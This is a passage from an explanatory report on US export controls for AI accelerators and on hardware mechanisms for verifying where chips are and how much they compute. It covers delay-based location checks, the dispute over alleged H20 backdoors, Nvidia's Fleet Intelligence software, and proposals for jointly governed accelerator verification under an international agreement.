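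Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cited unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
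|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence package, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | More say for Congress over chip exports; no sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months | Agreed for the defence package, not yet law |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Agreed for the defence package, not yet law |
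| Remote Access Security Act | Power for the Commerce Department to regulate the rental of chips in foreign data centres | Separate proposal |
| Commerce Department rules | Limits on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and on Chinese companies' use of large clusters abroad | Issued in November 2026 |

### Distance from a timed reply

The ping method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The check works much like a TPM quote with a stopwatch:

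1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signal has to make the journey twice, so

`maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time / 2`

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because that round trip would take at least 26 ms. Without the signature, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

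If signing takes 2 ms, only 8 ms remain for the round trip, so the chip must be within 800 km. Subtracting the signing time is safe only if the chip is known to be unable to sign faster. The calculation can also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. The full 10 ms then gives a limit of 1,500 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.

A slow reply reveals little about a chip's location. A chip that replies after 30 ms could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Kuala Lumpur or Hong Kong. The delay might come from distance, a congested network or an owner deliberately delaying the reply. A useful rule therefore has to require a fast reply to a particular landmark and treat a slow or missing one as a reason to investigate.

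*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements from several landmark servers. Each measurement gives a circle around one server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The result is still coarse, since every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to a circle's radius. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't determine which side of a border a data centre is on when the border is only a few kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly rates the method as feasible but of relatively low precision.

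Avellar and Grunewald think it could work sooner. They include it among methods that would take about a year to introduce, and cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Each chip would need its own secret key, which Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing in a TPM or something similar.

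They also list ways to cheat. An owner can send traffic by a roundabout route to make a chip seem farther away, or use fast private lines to make it seem nearer. Private lines mainly distort estimates based on ordinary internet speeds. A direct fibre can shorten the delay to the physical minimum but no further, so the maximum distance in the formula still holds. An attacker who controls a landmark server is more dangerous, because the server can report any delay the attacker chooses. A copied key would defeat the check, since it could be used to answer from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

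The method cannot detect diversion before installation, because chips in a crate cannot respond. It would still have helped in a case that US prosecutors brought in 2026 against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped smuggle servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not have produced the correct signatures.

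### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to perform within American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to allow it again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

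The CAC gave two reasons, as quoted in English by TRT World: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had "mature" technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reports the second as a claim that the technology was built into the H20. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and said it was acting to protect Chinese users' networks and data.

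The first ground was true, and Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions the American bill as context for the summons. But a proposal to add a function to future chips is not evidence that current ones contain it. If anything, it suggests that the lawmakers thought current chips lacked the function.

In support of the second ground, the CAC's statement named no expert and included no test result, firmware sample or description of how the shutdown would work. The regulator instead asked Nvidia for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). That request was hard for Nvidia to satisfy, because documents cannot prove that a chip has no hidden function. The claim of a backdoor in the H20 therefore remains an allegation.

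The claim about location tracking had some technical basis. The H20 and H100 are both Hopper-generation chips, and the H100 prototype shows that a Hopper chip can take part in a location check. The check probably needs suitable software on the host computer and a network connection, both of which the chip's owner can control. The prototype does not support the claim about remote shutdown.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

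Nvidia first replied that its chips had no backdoors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The reply did not mention tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that a longer statement followed within a week, in English and Chinese. Using both languages suited Nvidia, which was trying to reassure Beijing while lobbying Washington.

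Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shutdown control would be a single point of failure. Anyone who learned how to use it, including a criminal or hostile state, could disable every chip that contained it. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the damage could spread well beyond AI. The company adds that the law rightly requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, and that mandating a kill switch would force them to create one.

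Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government recover the keys through an escrow system. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and users doubted the security of systems they knew contained a government backdoor. The example is an argument against secret or privileged access to a chip, but it is a weaker argument against a location check, because signing a random number gives the server no control over the chip and no access to its data.

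Nvidia also responds to the comparison with smartphones, whose owners can find or erase a lost phone remotely. It regards these features as optional software that the user controls, unlike a permanent hardware switch. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the legal requirement Congress was considering, for a function that only reports a chip's location. In its statement, Nvidia argues mainly against a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act did not require.

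A Chinese ministry could not verify any of this from Nvidia's assurances. The company had a strong commercial interest in denying the allegation, and if American law had required it to install a secret function, it might not have been free to say so. No available evidence suggests that this happened.

### From optional to compulsory software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centre operators, which it presented as a way to save energy and find faults. The software could read data from the chips but could not change their settings. Nvidia repeated that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and this time added that they had no "hardware tracking technology". Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a location check based on communication delays, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

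TechSpot doubted how much an opt-in tool could achieve, and a smuggler would certainly have no reason to install it.

The finished product is called Fleet Intelligence. A program on each server collects measurements from the accelerator, which signs them with a key whose certificate leads to Nvidia's root key. The program sends the signed measurements to a service that Nvidia also runs, which compares them with the expected values for the firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Nvidia offers this integrity check on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, so it would not work on an H20. Nvidia's technical introduction to the product explains the check in some detail, but not how the service establishes a chip's location.

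Nvidia has published the source code of the program on the server, and customers can inspect the data before it leaves. Neither measure lets customers examine the accelerator's firmware or find out what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

The software became mandatory for some customers on 30 November 2026. Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips.

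Nvidia can still say that its hardware contains no tracking device, since the function is in software that a customer installs. But in 2025 it defended such software on the grounds that users consented to it, and a neocloud that must accept the software to get its chips has not consented in the same sense. A Chinese official could fairly point out that an optional American tool became a condition of business for these companies within a year.

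### What China distrusted

The CAC's complaint about the H20 concerned hidden behaviour, not the chip's algorithms. Adding SM2, SM3 and SM4 would not have addressed it, because a chip that signed its location replies with SM2 would reveal its position just as well as one that used ECDSA.

The CAC did not mention keys in its complaint either, though they would matter if China wanted to use the same technology for its own checks. Nvidia controls the root key and the service that evaluates the measurements. A Chinese ministry that used Fleet Intelligence to look for altered firmware would be relying on Nvidia, the company under suspicion, to verify its own product.

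Even a perfect inspection would not resolve the whole dispute. If Chinese engineers examined every circuit and line of firmware and found only a location function that worked exactly as publicly described, the backdoor claim would be false, but the chip would still report to a foreign government. Beijing could object to that on grounds of sovereignty without alleging deceit. In its statement, the CAC conflated the two complaints by citing the lawmakers' public proposal as support for a claim about secret functions.

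Attestation by a TPM is less provocative than the checks under the Chip Security Act because the verifier is usually the owner's employer or a service the owner wants to use. Under the Act, the verifier is a government that suspects the owner of breaking its law, and the owner gains little from the report beyond permission to buy the chip. Because of that suspicion, American officials would want a cryptographic signature and a timing measurement instead of a statement from the company.

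### Chip sales since the summons

The H20 soon became part of a wider dispute over whether China should buy American accelerators at all. Press reports in August and September 2025 described Chinese officials discouraging companies from using the H20, and then telling large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. These instructions were not published, so their exact scope is uncertain. They may have stemmed from security concerns, but they also helped Chinese chipmakers, much as the old licensing rules for the TPM had.

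The Trump administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers case by case, but opposed sales of Blackwell chips. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland. It had still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites a company statement from August that put revenue from Chinese data centres near zero. These figures do not show how much of the decline came from American restrictions and how much from Chinese pressure on buyers.

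If sales remain this low, the Chip Security Act will mostly affect accelerators in other countries. A Malaysian or Singaporean data centre would have to show the United States that its chips had not gone to China. Chinese companies renting computing power there would then be using monitored chips, whatever Beijing decides about imports.

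## What an accelerator specification could take from TPM 2.0

A location check only lets one government verify where a chip is. If rival states agreed to limit or monitor AI development, they would need much more information from accelerators, and each side would have to accept the same functions in its own data centres. Researchers have published several designs for such functions since 2025, but little of the hardware exists yet.

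### What the proposals would have accelerators do

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world that can read all the data and instructions passing between them. A sealed enclosure protects both chips. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs its reports. It could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the accelerator.

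The simplest task for an accelerator is to prove its identity. A verifier sends a nonce and the accelerator signs it, as a TPM does. Recent accelerators can already do this.

Reporting what a chip has computed is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outline a procedure:

1. The operator loads a job and declares, in a fixed format, whether it trains a model or runs one. The declaration also says which parts of memory will hold the data and the model's weights, the numbers it has learned.
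2. The accelerator's system software checks the declaration against the code and data it can see.
3. The software runs any agreed safety test on the model, or signs a record that the verifier can test later.

An operator could defeat this procedure by replacing the system software, so the procedure relies on secure boot to keep out unapproved software. The operator could also disguise a model's weights as something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

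A limit on the size of training runs requires a count of arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 has counters for this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated tamper-resistant counting as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

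A guarantee processor could also enforce limits by stopping a training run that exceeds an agreed number of operations, or by blocking large jobs that lack a current licence. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, since the same device could report on its use without blocking anything.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited progress in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons in that time. Ansari likewise finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

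These detailed designs come mainly from researchers at British and American institutions. Petrie and colleagues open with a statement from a 2024 meeting of AI scientists in Beijing, but the statement calls for international coordination in general and does not endorse any chip design. Chinese companies have some of the underlying technology. Baker and colleagues name Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine that processes it.

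### Algorithms and message formats

TPM 2.0 settled some questions for everyone and left others open:

| Layer | What TPM 2.0 settled | What it left to states and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A number for each algorithm, and commands that work with any of them | Which algorithms to require or trust |
| Message formats | The layout of commands and signed reports | Which optional functions a device must have |
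| Root keys | How to link an attestation key to an endorsement key | Whose certificates to accept |
| Chip design and firmware | How a chip should respond to each command | Whether a particular chip does only that |
| Reporting | What a signed report contains | Who may request it and what follows from it |
| Upkeep | The TCG revises the text | Whether to adopt a given edition |

This section describes the accelerator proposals as their authors do. The parallels with TPM 2.0 and the judgements about what rival states would accept are inferences.

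Algorithms are probably the easiest layer to reuse. Accelerators usually connect to a server through PCI Express, and *PCI/CMA and SPDM library*, a 2021 proposal for Linux, describes how a computer can check such devices using the SPDM protocol. The computer and the device first negotiate which algorithms to use, then the computer checks the device's certificate chain. Existing SPDM software supports SM2, SM3 and SM4 as well as their Western counterparts, so an accelerator specification could adopt TPM 2.0's numbered algorithms, or SPDM's equivalent, with little change.

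One of the designs in Ansari's survey would give up the flexibility of TPM 2.0. It spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the accelerator, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works and that only a signed licence can renew. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable thousands of them. But each block checks licences with fixed ECDSA circuits and a public key that the factory writes into permanent memory. China could not substitute SM2 or a key of its own, and a quantum computer that broke ECDSA could forge licences for every such chip. TPM 1.2 had a similar weakness because it relied on SHA-1, although the computer's ability to run did not depend on the TPM's algorithms.

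Message formats are about half finished. SPDM defines how a device reports its identity and firmware, but a report on computation also needs an agreed unit. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which engineers may count as one operation or two. If China and the United States chose differently, two accurate reports of the same job would differ by a factor of two. The specification would also have to define how to compare operations on 16-bit numbers with faster ones on 4-bit numbers, and how to count a calculation that a chip performs twice.

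TPM 2.0 could leave many functions optional because a buyer who needed a missing function could choose another chip. A state that wants to verify a rival's computing cannot choose the rival's chips. If the counter were optional, a chip without one could conform to the specification and still be useless for the agreement. Germany's complaint about loose conformity would therefore matter more for an accelerator specification than it did for the TPM.

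### Root keys and the power to sign updates

One TPM can hold two endorsement certificates, each from an authority that a different verifier trusts. The same arrangement would work for an accelerator's identity. However, an accelerator's firmware would also determine what the chip counts and blocks, so whoever signs its updates would control far more than a certificate authority does.

The chip's vendor normally has this power. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and giving the authority to the verifier, which would suit a verifier that distrusts the vendor but not the state whose data centres use the chips. For an agreement with enforceable rules, Petrie and colleagues propose that several key states, or a large majority of the participants, sign each update. With two states, the device would apply the rule

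`install update only if A's signature is valid AND B's signature is valid`

State A could sign with ECDSA and state B with SM2, a use of algorithm agility that the TPM never needed. An attacker would then have to forge both signatures, so each state would be safe even if the other's algorithm turned out to be weak.

Joint signing also gives each state a veto over updates, so either government could hold up the repair of a serious flaw. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might stop working unless they receive an update about every three months. Under both rules together, one state could shut down every accelerator in the scheme, including the other state's, by refusing to sign. Beijing and Washington would both have reason to reject what would effectively be a kill switch.

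States could avoid this by requiring joint signing only for changes to the rules and letting the devices keep running on old firmware. Baker and colleagues describe a similar compromise for licences. The host state's own chips would grant the licences, so the verifier could not withhold any, but it would learn of each one by watching all communication with those chips.

### Chip design and firmware

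The ISO/IEC edition of TPM 2.0 puts assurance levels out of scope, so each buyer has to decide whether to trust a manufacturer. States could approve the text without agreeing on which manufacturers to trust because they could still refuse the chips, but an accelerator agreement would have to settle that question.

Petrie and colleagues would make the guarantee processor's design fully open, perhaps building on open security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Experts from the other side would review each design decision and investigate any that the designers could not justify. The NSA's refusal to explain Simon and Speck suggests how much these explanations matter. Petrie and colleagues add that the industry still lacks standards for some components, including tamper protection suitable for accelerators.

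An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the published circuit. This destroys the chip, so they can only examine a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains an altered circuit, and the inspectors choose n chips at random, then

`chance of choosing at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n`

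If 1% of the chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, $30,000, the sample would cost about $9 million before any laboratory work. If all the chips have the same hidden circuit, even a sample of one will contain it, but the inspectors still have to recognise it among billions of transistors. Inspectors may also have to scan the memory that holds the first code a chip runs, because malicious firmware can report false information about itself.

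Experience with smaller chips is discouraging. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. A complete accelerator is far more complex than a TPM, and its designers face commercial pressure to put speed before security.

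For this reason, Baker and colleagues also consider separate monitoring devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that accelerators exchange, and sensors would measure the accelerators' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Both states could examine the same simple, open design, and technicians could add some versions to existing servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists retrofitted hardware as an option. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

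Separate devices have their own weaknesses. A tap could be used to spy on the data centre, and it reveals little about encrypted traffic without the key. The most capable taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the accelerator. Reasonably precise monitoring might also require one device per accelerator, or millions in total.

Still, this approach is closest to the original TPM, a small chip separate from the main processor. Lenovo could fit a Nationz TPM to a server with a foreign processor because the two were separate and connected in a standard way. An accelerator specification could likewise define a standard connector for monitoring devices, so that each state could supply devices from its own factories after the other had inspected them. The states would then need to agree on the connector and the inspections, but not on a single trusted manufacturer.

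### A false count with two valid signatures

Suppose an accelerator can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed for 30 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it performs

`0.4 × 10^15 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 operations`

The chip's counter has a hidden fault and reports about 5.2 × 10^20, half the true count. The chip puts this number in a report with the verifier's nonce and signs one copy with ECDSA for Washington and another with SM2 for Beijing. Both signatures are valid even though the number is wrong.

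Across a cluster, the error could hide a breach of a compute limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. If 15,000 of these chips trained a model for 30 days, they would perform about 1.56 × 10^25 operations but report 7.8 × 10^24, which is below a limit set at the EU's figure.

A TPM has the same problem, since its reports also depend on trustworthy hardware. But a TPM's verifier usually knows which register values to expect from approved software, whereas the right value for a counter depends on how much the operator used the chip. Compliance tests could run a job of known size and catch a counter that always reports half the true value, but they would miss one that does so only in jobs longer than a week.

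A power meter provides independent evidence. In a simplified case, the chip draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full speed, and its power draw rises linearly in between. At 40% it draws 340 watts and uses 245 kWh over 30 days. At the reported 20% it would have used 158 kWh. The verifier could then ask for an explanation and rerun part of the declared job on its own equipment to check whether inefficient software accounts for the difference.

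Smaller omissions are harder to detect. If the counter left out only 2% of the operations, the chip's power use would differ from the expected value by less than 5 watts, or about 1.4%, and variations between chips could easily mask that difference. Baker and colleagues therefore think external monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. They also warn that an untrusted designer might understate a chip's maximum speed, which would distort estimates based on it. Inspectors could compare the chip with known models or work out its speed from a scan of its circuits.

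### Who receives the reports, and who updates the rules

A TPM's owner, or the owner's employer, normally decides who receives its reports. In an agreement between states, the recipient would be a rival government or a body both governments had chosen, and a bad report could lead to inspections or sanctions.

The designs are meant to limit what that recipient learns. With flexHEGs, many devices could combine their records into a single signed statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Confidential computing could let a verifier test a model and receive only a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues propose running such tests on neutral equipment in a data centre that both sides have checked. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company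 secrets.

Baker and colleagues compare two kinds of verifier. States may trust a third party more readily, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of the United States or China. A technical specification cannot choose between the two, or determine whether a government would let any outsider query its military data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The dispute over the H20 suggests that such problems can block a function even when it works as its designers describe.

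An accelerator specification would also be harder to keep up to date. Adding SM2 encryption to the TPM specification took about five years, which was tolerable for an optional function. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows roughly a thousandfold in five years, so a numerical limit written into an international standard could be obsolete before its first review. TPM 2.0 keeps its registry and profiles separate from the library, and an accelerator specification could similarly define how to count operations in its main text and leave the limits to a separate document that governments control.

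Engineers could not wait for an ISO vote before repairing a flaw that let operators falsify reports. The signatories would need to agree on an emergency procedure for security fixes, with a deadline for both sides to review a fix and a rule for what happens if they disagree.

### How accelerators differ from TPMs

The greatest difference between a TPM and an AI chip is probably the owner's position. A TPM's owner generally wants accurate reports, whereas an AI chip operator that is secretly breaking an agreement wants false ones, has the chips in its own building and may have a government's help. The French certificate for Nationz's NS350 covered attackers of moderate ability, but Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs to resist states. Ansari considers making tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras, more realistic than making it impossible. That would be technically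 easier, but it requires regular access for inspectors, which no TPM ever did.

The market for accelerators is also much more concentrated. A state that distrusted Infineon's TPM could have a domestic company build a substitute for a few dollars at most, but it could not replace a leading accelerator so easily. Concentration makes a common function easier to introduce, because a handful of companies could put it in most new chips. It also gives those companies' home governments more power over everyone else. Ansari warns that the opportunity to introduce such a function is shrinking, while the necessary research will take years.

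As more countries learn to make advanced chips, more of them have to agree. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state with its own chip production could gradually leave an agreement by making accelerators without guarantee processors. A shared specification therefore matters most once China can supply itself with advanced chips, but China could also most easily do without a shared specification at that point.

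Export controls weaken the commercial motive as well. A foreign TPM maker that added SM2, SM3 and SM4 could hope to sell more chips in China, especially after the reforms of 2017 and 2020. But Nvidia told investors in November 2026 to expect no revenue from China, so supporting Chinese algorithms or paying for a Chinese inspection would bring it no sales there. Governments would have to require these functions or pay for them.

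Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create demand for secure reporting functions, and the Chip Security Act may do that. But those functions would help American officials locate chips. If manufacturers developed them for that purpose first, Chinese officials would probably still regard a later international version as an American tracking system.

Mistakes would also cost far more with accelerators than with TPMs. The TPM's designers aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

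### Where states could agree on a specification

An industry consortium would draft the technical parts fastest. The TCG and DMTF, the industry association that maintains SPDM, both have the relevant experience. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) lets both members and non-members reproduce DMTF documents, which helps companies that cannot or will not join. But a consortium's members sell the products that the rules would restrict. They would probably agree on how an accelerator proves its identity long before they agreed to put it in a sealed enclosure with a processor that can stop it.

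ISO and IEC could then give the text international standing. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), published that February in collaboration with DMTF, shows that a consortium's device-security protocol can still become an international standard. Publication does not reveal how China or the United States voted, so it is not evidence that either country supported the standard. The main limitation, as with the TPM, is that a country can approve a standard without adopting it. China was able to approve the TPM standard in 2015 while continuing to exclude foreign TPMs. But an accelerator agreement would fail if a major state voted for the text and then left the functions out of its data centres. National bodies also have no power to inspect factories or hold firmware keys.

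Only governments can make those commitments, and the United States and China have recently begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry described regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

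The agenda remained modest in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the APEC summit of 18–19 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

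None of these announced topics involves functions in accelerators. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to set up incident notification, but not technical cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. At a panel discussion VOA also covered, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by contrast, assumes committed support from key decision-makers, of which there is little sign yet.

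The most workable arrangement would probably be for a consortium to draft the algorithms, message formats and monitoring connector, and for ISO and IEC to publish them. An agreement between governments would then name a particular edition and add the limits, signing keys and inspection rights. This would keep the politically difficult decisions out of the technical vote, much as TPM 2.0 kept the choice of algorithms out of the library specification.

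The dialogue could start with a small experiment instead of an agreement. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for attacks by independent experts, and Petrie and colleagues think even a few prototypes could support useful trials. Each country could build a simple power meter or network tap to a shared open design, exchange samples and try to break the other's device. Neither would have to hand over an advanced accelerator or admit inspectors to a working data centre. American export rules might still restrict which design documents engineers could share, so the organisers would have to choose components that both governments were willing to disclose.
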